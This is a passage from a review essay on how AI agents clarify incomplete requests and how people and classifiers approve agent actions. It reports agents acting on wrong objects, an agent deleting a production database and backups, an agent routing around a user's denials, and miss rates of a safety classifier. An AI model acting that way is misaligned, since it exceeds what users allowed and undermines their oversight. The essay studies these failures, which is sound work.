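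The checklist also matches the test, since the tree's five main branches are the same five headings that organise the hidden intents and the requirement lists used for scoring. Real users' wishes aren't already sorted under those headings, so the tree may work less well for them.

Scores also tended to rise as the interview went on, when the researchers generated a document every five topics from the preferences recorded so far. Some increase is almost inevitable, since each completed topic adds text and the judge gives credit for mentioning a topic. A useful control would have the model answer its own questions. If the score rose almost as fast, most of the improvement would come from writing more rather than from consulting the user.

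### From the document to the website

To test whether better documents lead to better products, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 build full websites from documents written without dialogue and from documents written with the tree. The same model then scored the websites against the original requirements. The average score was 0.338 without dialogue and 0.656 with the tree, a larger gain than any in the main results.

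It is reassuring that the improvement remains once the websites are built, though having one model both build and judge them is not ideal. Human judges also scored the tree's websites higher than those without dialogue, which they gave 0.453. They judged only websites that could be deployed, so their scores leave out the worst outcome for a user, a website that doesn't run. This may also be why they scored the websites without dialogue higher than the model did.

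When a finished website lacks a feature, the interviewer may never have learned about it, or the builder may have ignored it. *SWE-Clar* (2026) measures these two problems separately. A coding agent questions a simulated client about incomplete requirements, and a supervising model checks each reply before the agent sees it. Acceptance tests then score the software the agent builds, while the agent's answers to questions about the requirements measure what it learned from the conversation. Applied to the requirement tree, this design would show whether an API was missing because the interviewer failed to ask about it or because the builder failed to implement it.

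### Can a model stand in for the user?

Nearly all of these results depend on DeepSeek-R1 answering as a person would. Zhou and colleagues checked this on 272 unfinished dialogues. Human annotators and the model each read the hidden intent and gave the next answer. The annotators agreed with one another 72.2% of the time and with the model 67.7% of the time.

These numbers measure different things, although they are close. The researchers compared the model only with answers the annotators agreed on, which leaves about 196 of the 272 dialogues. Even where the annotators agreed, DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer about a third of the time. Errors at this rate could matter a good deal in a method where each answer shapes later questions, but the researchers checked only single answers, not whole interviews.

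Some of the agreement is also luck, because the questions have short lists of answers. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a random answer matched the standard a quarter of the time, DeepSeek-R1's kappa would be (0.677 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.57. Jin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 between their simulated user and real users, based on 33 real interviews with 555 turns. Their kappa measures agreement on when a user reveals a hidden requirement, not on which option they pick, but it suggests that simulation can be reasonably faithful in this kind of task.

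Other evidence about simulated users is less encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with customers' requests. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike than the people. They volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the user could change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

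A cooperative user probably inflates the results of both kinds of dialogue, which weakens their comparison with the coding tools more than the comparison between the tree and free-form dialogue. But a simulated user also never gets bored and answers the last question as carefully as the first, which favors the tree if it asks more questions than free-form dialogue.

The simulated user's preferences are also unusually well defined. It has a complete written account of them and must answer "don't care" to any question the account doesn't cover. The interviewer can therefore infer from each "don't care" that the point won't be scored. Few real users could say so exactly what they do and don't care about, and the users who most need help haven't yet decided what they want.

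The model that judges the documents has been checked less against people. Zhou and colleagues found that three model judges agreed with one another 87% to 90% of the time on 80 evaluations. Human annotators also rejected only 0.5% of the listed requirements as unreasonable. Neither check shows whether a person would agree that a document satisfies a requirement, and three models can share a bias towards long, polished documents. Jin and colleagues compared their model judge with experts and found a kappa of 0.72, but that judge made the narrower decision of whether a question had drawn out a requirement. The benchmark *WebDevJudge* tests model judges against human preferences between pairs of finished websites.

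### What happens with real people

Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert, who used the tree with GPT-5 on ten cases. Scores again rose as the interview went on, and the participant said the system gave them detailed control. But like the simulated user, the participant worked from assigned requirements, and they didn't try free-form dialogue for comparison. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they need more real users to find out how much people differ.

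The experiments don't test the method on anyone with wishes of their own, or measure how long or tiring the interviews are. They also don't compare the tree with direct approval, because the coding tools accepted every step automatically.

Studies of other systems fill a few of these gaps, though none repeats the comparison. *Prism* (2026) measured effort by recording the time spent, the length of the conversation and brain activity as 20 participants used four systems that ask users to clarify complex requests. Participants spent the least time and showed the least brain activity with the system the paper is named after. But brain activity is a rough proxy for effort. The study also compares only ways of asking questions, so it can't show whether answering them beforehand takes less effort than repairing a bad result afterwards.

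People can also judge documents based on their own ideas. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Hymel and Johnson in which 50 people each submitted an idea for a project. GPT-4 and a human expert each turned every idea into requirements, and the person who had submitted the idea, the only one who knew the intent, rated both versions. GPT-4's requirements scored higher for alignment and about the same for completeness. However, the comparison didn't include clarifying questions, and people may approve of a plausible feature that they would never have missed.

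In a study of OntoAgent, the system from *From Chat to Interview*, people took part in the interviews themselves and rated it 15% higher than the best competing systems for drawing out requirements and 10% higher for efficient questioning. But the scenarios were set in advance, and all the participants had training or experience in requirements analysis, so they were not typical of the non-experts the tree is meant for.

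Agreeing on requirements beforehand also leaves plenty to improve later. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) compared two systems for building applications, with 30 participants acting as the applications' owners. In both, the owner confirmed a statement of requirements before work began and could try out versions as they appeared. One system added agents to simulate users, test for faults and check each version against the owner's stated wishes. Twenty participants preferred the application built with the extra checks, three preferred the other, and seven rated them about equally. The later checks would probably have made less difference if the confirmed requirements had captured everything that mattered.

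*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of small choices with real people. Aporia is a programming assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a feature before it writes the code. For software that manages papers submitted to a conference, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. It gives reasons for each answer, lets the programmer add a comment, and keeps all the decisions in an editable list. In early trials, people found it too demanding to write their own answer to every question, so the researchers switched to yes-or-no questions and showed five at a time.

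Fourteen programmers each completed one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, which mostly wrote a plan for them to review. The tasks were deliberately open, so participants had to decide who should see which details of a paper or how to choose suitable reviewers. This is closer to acting on their own intent than following a hidden document would be.

Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described the rules their software enforced, and the researchers checked these descriptions against the code. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the described rules contradicted what the software did, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One participant, for example, believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open a paper's PDF.

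This measures whether people know what they got, which differs slightly from whether they got what they wanted. The two are connected because an owner who wrongly believes the PDFs are private has no reason to ask for a fix. The result is also more convincing than a satisfaction rating because the researchers could check whether participants were right.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and nine of the 14 said Aporia raised points they hadn't considered. They didn't report a significantly heavier workload, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The tasks had a fixed length, so the study couldn't show whether working with Aporia takes longer. The participants were programmers who used AI agents several times a week, and a shop owner might find the same questions much harder.

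Four participants found some of the questions irrelevant, and one of the four complained that they were either too detailed or too obvious. Another participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions without thinking deeply. Aporia records such a "yes" like any other decision and writes tests to check that the code matches it.

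## Which questions are worth the user's time?

A quick answer to one question might save an afternoon of rework, while a user who clicks "yes" to another without thinking has spent time and told the agent almost nothing. Decision theory has a rule for telling such questions apart, based on the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent gets an answer before it acts.

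### The rule, and two cases

The agent compares acting now with acting after an answer. If it acts now, it picks whatever has the best expected result given everything it is unsure about. If it asks first, it can pick the best action for the answer it hears. It doesn't know the answer yet, so it averages over the possible answers according to how likely each one is:

value of asking = Σ P(y) × max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)]

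Here y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, a is an action the agent could take, and U(a) is how good the result would be for the user. E stands for the expected value and "max" for the best available action. The agent should ask when the value of asking is greater than the burden on the user.

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on last quarter's sales. "Quarter" could mean a calendar quarter or a quarter of the company's financial year. The agent leans towards the calendar quarter, with a 30% chance of being wrong, and redoing the report would take 40 minutes. If it acts now, the expected rework is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes. Asking takes half a minute and prevents the rework, so it saves 11.5 minutes on average. Asking saves time whenever the chance of error is above 0.5 / 40 = 1.25%, so it would be worthwhile even if the agent were 98% sure.

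The same report has a bar chart, and the agent has no idea which colour the manager prefers. If it gets the colour wrong half the time and changing it takes half a minute, the expected loss is 15 seconds, less than the half minute the question would take. Even if the agent were certain to pick the wrong colour, asking would save no time. It should choose a colour and tell the manager which one it chose, since the manager can fix a wrong colour quickly only after noticing it.

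The agent is less sure about the colour than about the quarter, so it would ask about the colour first if it asked whenever its confidence dropped below a set level. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to such confidence thresholds because they need separate tuning for each task, and criticise other existing methods for ignoring the stakes of each decision. Their own method has the agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires from the user.

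An answer can also tell the agent something about the user without helping it choose. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights run by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers can't help the agent choose between them, but asking when the user has to arrive can settle the choice.

The paper's appendix has a mathematical version. An agent has to guess the result of a coin toss, and it may first learn either that result or an unrelated number between 1 and K. If K is 1,024, the number carries ten bits of information and the coin toss carries one, so an agent that picks questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty would ask for the number. It would then still guess correctly only half the time, whereas learning the result of the toss would make it right every time.

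### Why the rule is hard to apply

The report and chart examples included the figures, but a real agent has to supply its own values for the 30%, the 40 minutes and the half minute.

The agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong to get the first figure. If it never considers that the company might use a financial year, it will put that chance at zero and see no value in asking. The rule can therefore only rank questions the agent has already thought of.

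The 40-minute figure applies only if the manager spots the mistake. If nobody does, the company may plan its budget around the wrong three months. Some mistakes have no sensible repair time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of an agent at the company PocketOS that was supposed to work in a test environment but deleted the production database and its backups. Car-rental businesses depended on that system.

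The downsides of asking are also hard to measure. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides them into the interruption itself, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when questions become excessive. The delay alone can vary enormously. A half-minute question delays the agent by about half a minute if the manager is at the screen, but an agent that asks at six in the evening may do nothing until nine the next morning. *LHAW* states the value-of-information rule but leaves how to value the user's time to future work.

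People also give wrong answers. If one manager in ten picks the wrong quarter, asking still leaves an expected 4 minutes of rework, so the question is worth 8 minutes instead of 12. The value of an answer changes during a task as the agent completes work the answer would have guided.

The CLEAT experiments suggest how much depends on these estimates. They include a method, adapted from Dong and colleagues' idea, that asks the user a question when the expected benefit passes a tuned threshold. The method raised a small model's score from 26.7% to 49.2% on a travel-planning test, but lowered the score from 49.1% to 39.0% on a guessing game called Telepathy. Although this wasn't Dong and colleagues' own system, the results show that an agent can follow a sensible rule and still do worse than one that follows none.

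### Gaps the agent doesn't notice

Four sets of experiments from 2026 measure what agents do when a request leaves something out. They use different tasks and models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but together they distinguish three failures: not noticing the gap, noticing it but guessing, and asking too many questions.

In the study of deep research agents, Wen and colleagues sorted responses to incomplete questions by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The last was the most common overall. When the researchers removed all the important details from questions in one collection, ResearchQA, the agent Tongyi-DR showed no awareness of the gap in 93% of its answers and asked about it in 1%. GPT-5.4 asked most often, in 18% of cases, and showed no awareness in 74%. Its average quality score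 on that collection fell from 0.61 with the complete questions to 0.22 without those details.

Asking about every missing detail would also be a mistake. In two of Wen and colleagues' examples, an edit removed a detail that limited the question's scope, but only the first edit left a gap worth asking about. The first question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the operation wasn't mentioned, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The second question was about methotrexate for "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis. When the severity wasn't mentioned, the agent still covered the severe cases and kept its perfect score.

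Missing constraints are even easier to overlook. In AM-Bench, where agents did computer tasks from incomplete instructions, Huang and colleagues found that agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal and 4.9% of runs with a missing constraint. Questions about constraints would often have been valuable. Of the few missing-constraint runs where an agent did ask, 64.8% involved a task that the same model and harness had completed properly when given full instructions.

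The wording of the tests may have discouraged such questions. One printed example asks the agent to schedule a meeting. The complete version forbids it to open protected profiles. The version without that constraint also tells the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. This gives the agent little reason to ask for permission, so 4.9% may be lower than the rate for a request that says nothing about access.

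How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. On underspecified tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro requested clarification in 47% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3% in the OpenClaw harness. So a low rate of questions doesn't prove that the model failed to notice missing information.

### Noticing the gap and guessing

An agent that sees a gap in its instructions may fill it with an assumption. This is fine for the colour of a chart, but a wrong assumption in a long research report can mean running the whole search again. Wen and colleagues found that, in three of the four conditions they tested, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the gap. They suggest that agents noticed the serious gaps and missed the mild ones, which were easier to fill correctly. If so, stating the assumption did no harm. It may even have helped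 in a way the scores don't measure, because a reader who sees the assumption knows where the report may have gone wrong.

Guessing is more dangerous when the agent changes things. Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderspecBench, from 69 kinds of task in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Typical tasks are deleting an old branch of a code repository and restarting a service. The researchers wrote each task in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts in all, by varying three things:

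- whether the request makes clear what the user wants done (four levels)
- whether it identifies the exact object, or says something like "the old one" when several would fit (four levels)
- whether the action affects a contained area or a shared production system, where mistakes spread and can't be undone (two levels).

The correct action and the environment stayed the same throughout. Five combinations of model and coding tool ran the tasks without asking anyone to approve their actions, and a program checked what they changed.

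According to the abstract, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, by changing the wrong object or by doing more than the task required. These percentages count only the runs in which the agent acted. Agents often stopped without changing anything, so the range across all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. The lower range measures how often a vague instruction led an agent to cross a boundary in the test, and the higher range measures how often an agent did so once it had decided to go ahead.

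Unclear targets hurt the agents' performance most. When the request named a unique object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest references, this fell to 8.6%, and 75.1% of actions hit a wrong object. In the logs, Ji and colleagues saw agents pick a plausible candidate from what was visible and act on it without checking which one the user meant.

Under the value-of-information rule, the stakes should matter as much as the uncertainty. The same question is worth ten times as much if the possible loss is ten times larger. But agents acted about as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as in contained areas (65.5%), and about as accurately. Claude Code with the model Haiku 4.5, the combination that asked most often, asked in 42.0% of low-stakes runs and 47.1% of high-stakes runs.

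Ji and colleagues explain this by whether the agent has something specific to ask about. If three branches match "the old one", the agent can easily tell what to ask, whereas the word "production" signals danger without pointing to a missing fact. The result is limited because the researchers varied the stakes only through wording, at two levels, and used fairly small models, but the stakes had almost no effect in any of the five combinations. A person writing rules for an agent could partly compensate by requiring a question before certain kinds of action, however confident the agent is.

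Models also differed greatly in how often they asked. DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7% of runs and acted in 83.0%. It had the highest share of correct runs, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first, but it also had the highest share of runs that crossed a boundary.

### Asking too much

Pu and colleagues studied longer jobs, including office work and software repairs. They took tasks that agents could at least partly do, deleted one or two pieces of information, and ran agents on the results to see whether the deletion mattered. This produced 285 incomplete tasks, some of which agents could still finish by working out what was missing. Agents could question a simulated user who knew the full instructions.

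The answers helped, but agents didn't make full use of them. With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved each of 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of them when information was missing, and 78% when information was missing but it could ask questions.

Agents that asked more questions didn't always succeed more often. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both improved by 32 percentage points on these tasks when they could ask, but Sonnet asked 186 questions over 300 attempts and GPT-5.2 asked about 480. A model that reviewed the questions judged that, of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked anything, it asked unnecessary questions in 38% and too little in 21%, so an agent that asks many questions can still miss information it needs. The most common fault across models was poor wording, usually because the agent packed several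 questions into one.

On repairs to real software, the drawback of asking too little was clearer. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of attempts, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

Pu and colleagues compare agents by improvement per question. This measure favours agents that ask very little. Gemini 3 Pro had the best figure on the office tasks, but it asked in only 18% of attempts and its success rate rose by less than five points. An agent that asked only its most useful question would score even higher while leaving many other problems unsolved. The value-of-information rule depends on what the next question adds rather than on the average of all the questions so far.

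Another of their experiments makes it possible to estimate this. They gave Sonnet different descriptions of the user and counted the questions it asked on the MCP-Atlas tasks. The score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent reached.

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
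| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Present and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. The next 80 questions added 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. The data cover one model and a simulated user, and the smaller differences could be noise, but the results suggest that the benefit of each extra question falls quickly. They also show that an agent can adjust when someone tells it how busy the user is. Whether the last 80 questions were worthwhile depends on whether the user would accept 80 interruptions for a few more completed checkpoints.

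### Training an agent on the value of its questions

Telling an agent how busy the user is changes how much it asks, but doesn't teach it which questions help. Huang and colleagues (not the team behind AM-Bench) invented CLEAT, a training method that directly measures which questions help.

The difficulty is that success after a question doesn't show that the question caused it, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. CLEAT therefore runs the same situation both ways:

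1. Pause a practice conversation at some point and list the things the agent could ask about, such as a travel date or a budget.
2. Let the agent finish the task several times without making it ask anything, though it may still ask questions of its own.
3. Go back to the same point, with the same hidden user goal, and let the agent finish several times after asking one of the listed questions.
4. Subtract the average result without the added question from the average result with it.

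A question's residual query value is how much asking it improves the agent's results. If the agent books a suitable flight in 80% of runs when it asks about the arrival time and in 50% when it doesn't, the question's value is 0.3. A small model called the controller learns to predict this value from the conversation alone. The agent learns from the same runs through reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

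This differs from the textbook rule, which assumes that the recipient makes the best possible use of the answer. An agent that ignores the arrival time gains nothing from asking about it. The value of a question therefore changes as the agent learns, so CLEAT keeps measuring it. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early on, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked.

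With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its test settings. Its largest gain was in travel planning, where it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Some gains were under one percentage point. Choosing training questions by how much information they would reveal did worse than using CLEAT's measure in all six settings tested. In two of them, airline and telecom customer service, it did worse than using no guidance at all. This may be because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

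The agent still left many requests only partly clarified. On questions with missing information, CLEAT's answers were correct 48.4% of the time, but the agent resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of cases.

CLEAT can account for the burden each question places on the user, but it sets that burden to zero unless the benchmark supplies a value. With the burden at zero, even the question about the chart's colour is worth asking, because the answer saves an average of 15 seconds. The method also must replay the same moment repeatedly with the same user goal, which is easy in a simulation but nearly impossible with a person. All its users were simulated, and the agent chose its questions from a fixed menu.

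### Learning from "don't care"

When a user answers "don't care" in the requirement tree, the question has probably wasted their time. Zhou and colleagues used these answers, which an ordinary conversation already provides, to train the mid-sized open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to conduct the interviews.

The user reward for the interview on one topic is:

user reward = −(number of "don't care" answers) ÷ (length of the interview)

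If the user answers "don't care" to one of four questions, the reward is −0.25, and the best possible reward is zero. Nobody has to read the finished requirements document to calculate the reward, so in principle a company could collect it from its customers as they use the product.

Two further rewards stand in for an expert who knows what the user really wants. The progress reward comes from a language model that judges whether the summary of each topic brought the record closer to the hidden intent. The outcome reward is the alignment score of the finished document. The combined formula is:

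total reward = (1/n) × Σ (progress reward + user reward) + 0.5 × outcome reward

The sum runs over the topics in an interview, and n seems to be the number of topics. For example, in an interview with two topics, the judge might give 1 for progress and 0 for none. The first topic makes progress but gets one "don't care" in four answers, so it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The second makes no progress and gets no "don't care", so it scores 0. If the final document scores 0.6, the total is 0.75 ÷ 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.675.

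Training covered only the first two branches of the tree, and the other three served as a test of whether the skill carried over. These are the alignment scores with the same supporting models as in training:

| Reward used in training | Product overview | Core functions | Non-functional requirements | Business rules | User experience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.606 | 0.554 | 0.539 | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.527 or 0.532 |
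| User | 0.628 | 0.590 | 0.522 | 0.496 | 0.443 | 0.536 |
| User and outcome | 0.598 | 0.558 | 0.524 | 0.526 | 0.452 | 0.532 |
| User, outcome and progress | 0.645 | 0.595 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.559 |

The main results give the starting model an average of 0.527, but the table that compares the rewards gives 0.532 for the same five scores. Those scores do average 0.532, and the other rows are also plain averages, so 0.532 is the better baseline. With that baseline, the gain from user feedback alone falls from 0.009 to 0.004, or a fifth of one requirement on a list of 50. All three rewards together raise the average by 0.027, to 0.559.

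Zhou and colleagues write that both kinds of training improved the branches left out of training, but with user feedback alone, two of the three got worse. Non-functional requirements fell by 0.017 and business rules by 0.028, while user experience rose by 0.007. When GPT-5 revised the tree and wrote the document, all three improved with both kinds of training, and the overall average rose from 0.616 to 0.629 with user feedback and to 0.659 with all the rewards. Without margins of error, the smallest of these changes are hard to tell from chance.

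How much each expert reward contributes is also uncertain. Adding the outcome reward to the user reward lowered the average from 0.536 to 0.532 in the first setting but raised it from 0.629 to 0.655 with GPT-5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that every reward helps, which the result in the first setting doesn't support.

For a real product, the row for user feedback alone matters most. The progress and outcome rewards both require a written statement of what the user wants, which would make the interview unnecessary. Even the user feedback was simulated by a separate model, which the researchers trained to save time. Its answers matched the human annotators' consensus 70.7% of the time.

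### How the penalty could favour easy questions

Training also made the interviews shorter, which Zhou and colleagues count as greater efficiency. Shorter interviews are more efficient only if the model dropped the questions that didn't matter. The "don't care" penalty doesn't ensure this, because it depends on how often users have an opinion, and people have opinions about many unimportant things.

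An agent working on an online shop could ask the owner what colour the buttons should be, or whether the shop must keep its customers' data in a particular country. Nearly everyone has a view on the colour, so that question almost never draws a penalty, but a wrong guess takes only half a minute to fix. Suppose four owners in five don't care where the data is kept, and for the fifth a wrong guess means five hours of rebuilding. If the agent would otherwise guess wrong for that owner, asking about the data saves an average of 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes. The value-of-information rule therefore ranks the data question far above the colour question. Under the user reward, however, the data question averages −0.8, close to the worst possible score, while the colour question averages about zero.

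A model could also reduce its penalty without learning anything useful. It could ask the user to confirm what the request already says, or offer three appealing options on a minor point so that most people pick one. The formula doesn't penalize "don't know" answers, so it doesn't discourage questions the user can't understand.

The penalty matched the goal better in the experiment than it would in real use, because the simulated user said "don't care" about points that didn't affect the score. A real person may say it because they are tired or haven't yet seen why the question matters.

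The scores offer slight evidence of the problem. The two branches that got worse with user feedback alone cover topics such as security and business rules, while the one that improved covers the site's look and feel, where non-experts find it easier to have a preference. The changes are small and disappeared with GPT-5, so they are only a reason to look further. One check would be to list the questions the model stopped asking during training and have an expert estimate what each would have been worth.

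The expert rewards reduce the bias, because a document loses points if the interview skipped something the user wanted. But the alignment score counts every requirement equally, whether a mistake would take half a minute or five hours to fix. Weighting each requirement by the severity of a mistake would bring the reward closer to the value of information, although someone would first have to estimate how severe each mistake would be.

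## How well do people judge actions one at a time?

Users have to answer an agent's questions before they know exactly what it will do, however well it chooses those questions. With direct approval, users decide just before the agent runs a specific action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the user has to approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

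Seeing a concrete action makes some decisions easier. A lighting-shop owner who was never asked about email would still understand a request to email every past customer. Because nothing runs until someone agrees to it, a prompt can also expose a bad guess in time. For example, the user can see which branch the agent took "the old one" to mean before the agent deletes it.

But the protection depends on how closely the user pays attention, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

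### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex.

It could also mean that nearly all the actions were fine. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. A second model reviewed them instead and denied seven. If that model was roughly right, a person who studied every prompt would have approved about 99% of them, so careful and careless reviewers can have almost the same approval rate.

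Anthropic adds that users reject whole plans far more often than single actions, which shows that they don't accept everything. But a plan also contains more to object to. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them an action they should refuse.

### The planted command

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to the dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

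The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model that reviews actions in the user's place, and it blocked 89%. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
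| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the planted command's position at random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so some of the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been careless from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

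Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were paid to work on an artificial project and had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, which matters because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

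Evidence from real work suggests the same, but less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions, so they can't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

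### What the classifier gets wrong

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first check blocks when in doubt, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might force an update that overwrites the project's history. The request doesn't clearly cover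 that, and the classifier has to infer what the user meant from the same few words the agent had.

Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully reviewing every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which didn't test people who knew that a particular decision was important. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the planted commands through.

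### How developers handle the prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

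About three quarters of them also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at anything unexpected. If they really do, an approval rate averaged over all prompts would hide how much more closely they check the risky ones. But these are self-reports from volunteers recruited partly through online communities about AI agents. Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands that should have triggered this kind of scrutiny.

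Even users who read a request carefully may check details that don't show what the action will do. In the survey, 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

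Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for users to make an informed decision. Some reports involved both.

In most of these 105 cases, users had already turned the prompts off, so the trouble didn't come from misreading one. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same reaction at OpenAI, where frustrated users switched to full access or wrote very broad rules. Direct approval therefore drives people to abandon it, which is another weakness that experiments with compulsory prompts can't measure. The public reports, in turn, can't show how often prompts work, because people rarely post about a disaster they prevented by clicking "deny".

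Denying an action may not be enough either, because it blocks only that action and the agent still has the goal that led to it. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

### Showing people what an action would do

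Some actions look harmless in a prompt because the problem lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Midway through, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the file name is unremarkable, and nothing else in the prompt shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

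Their solution is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect in plain words: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give the auditor those rows. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the rule, so the user still has to judge that.

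Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and showed each person one of four screens. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of events. The fourth, a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence. Each participant judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones, for a total of 960 decisions.

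| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
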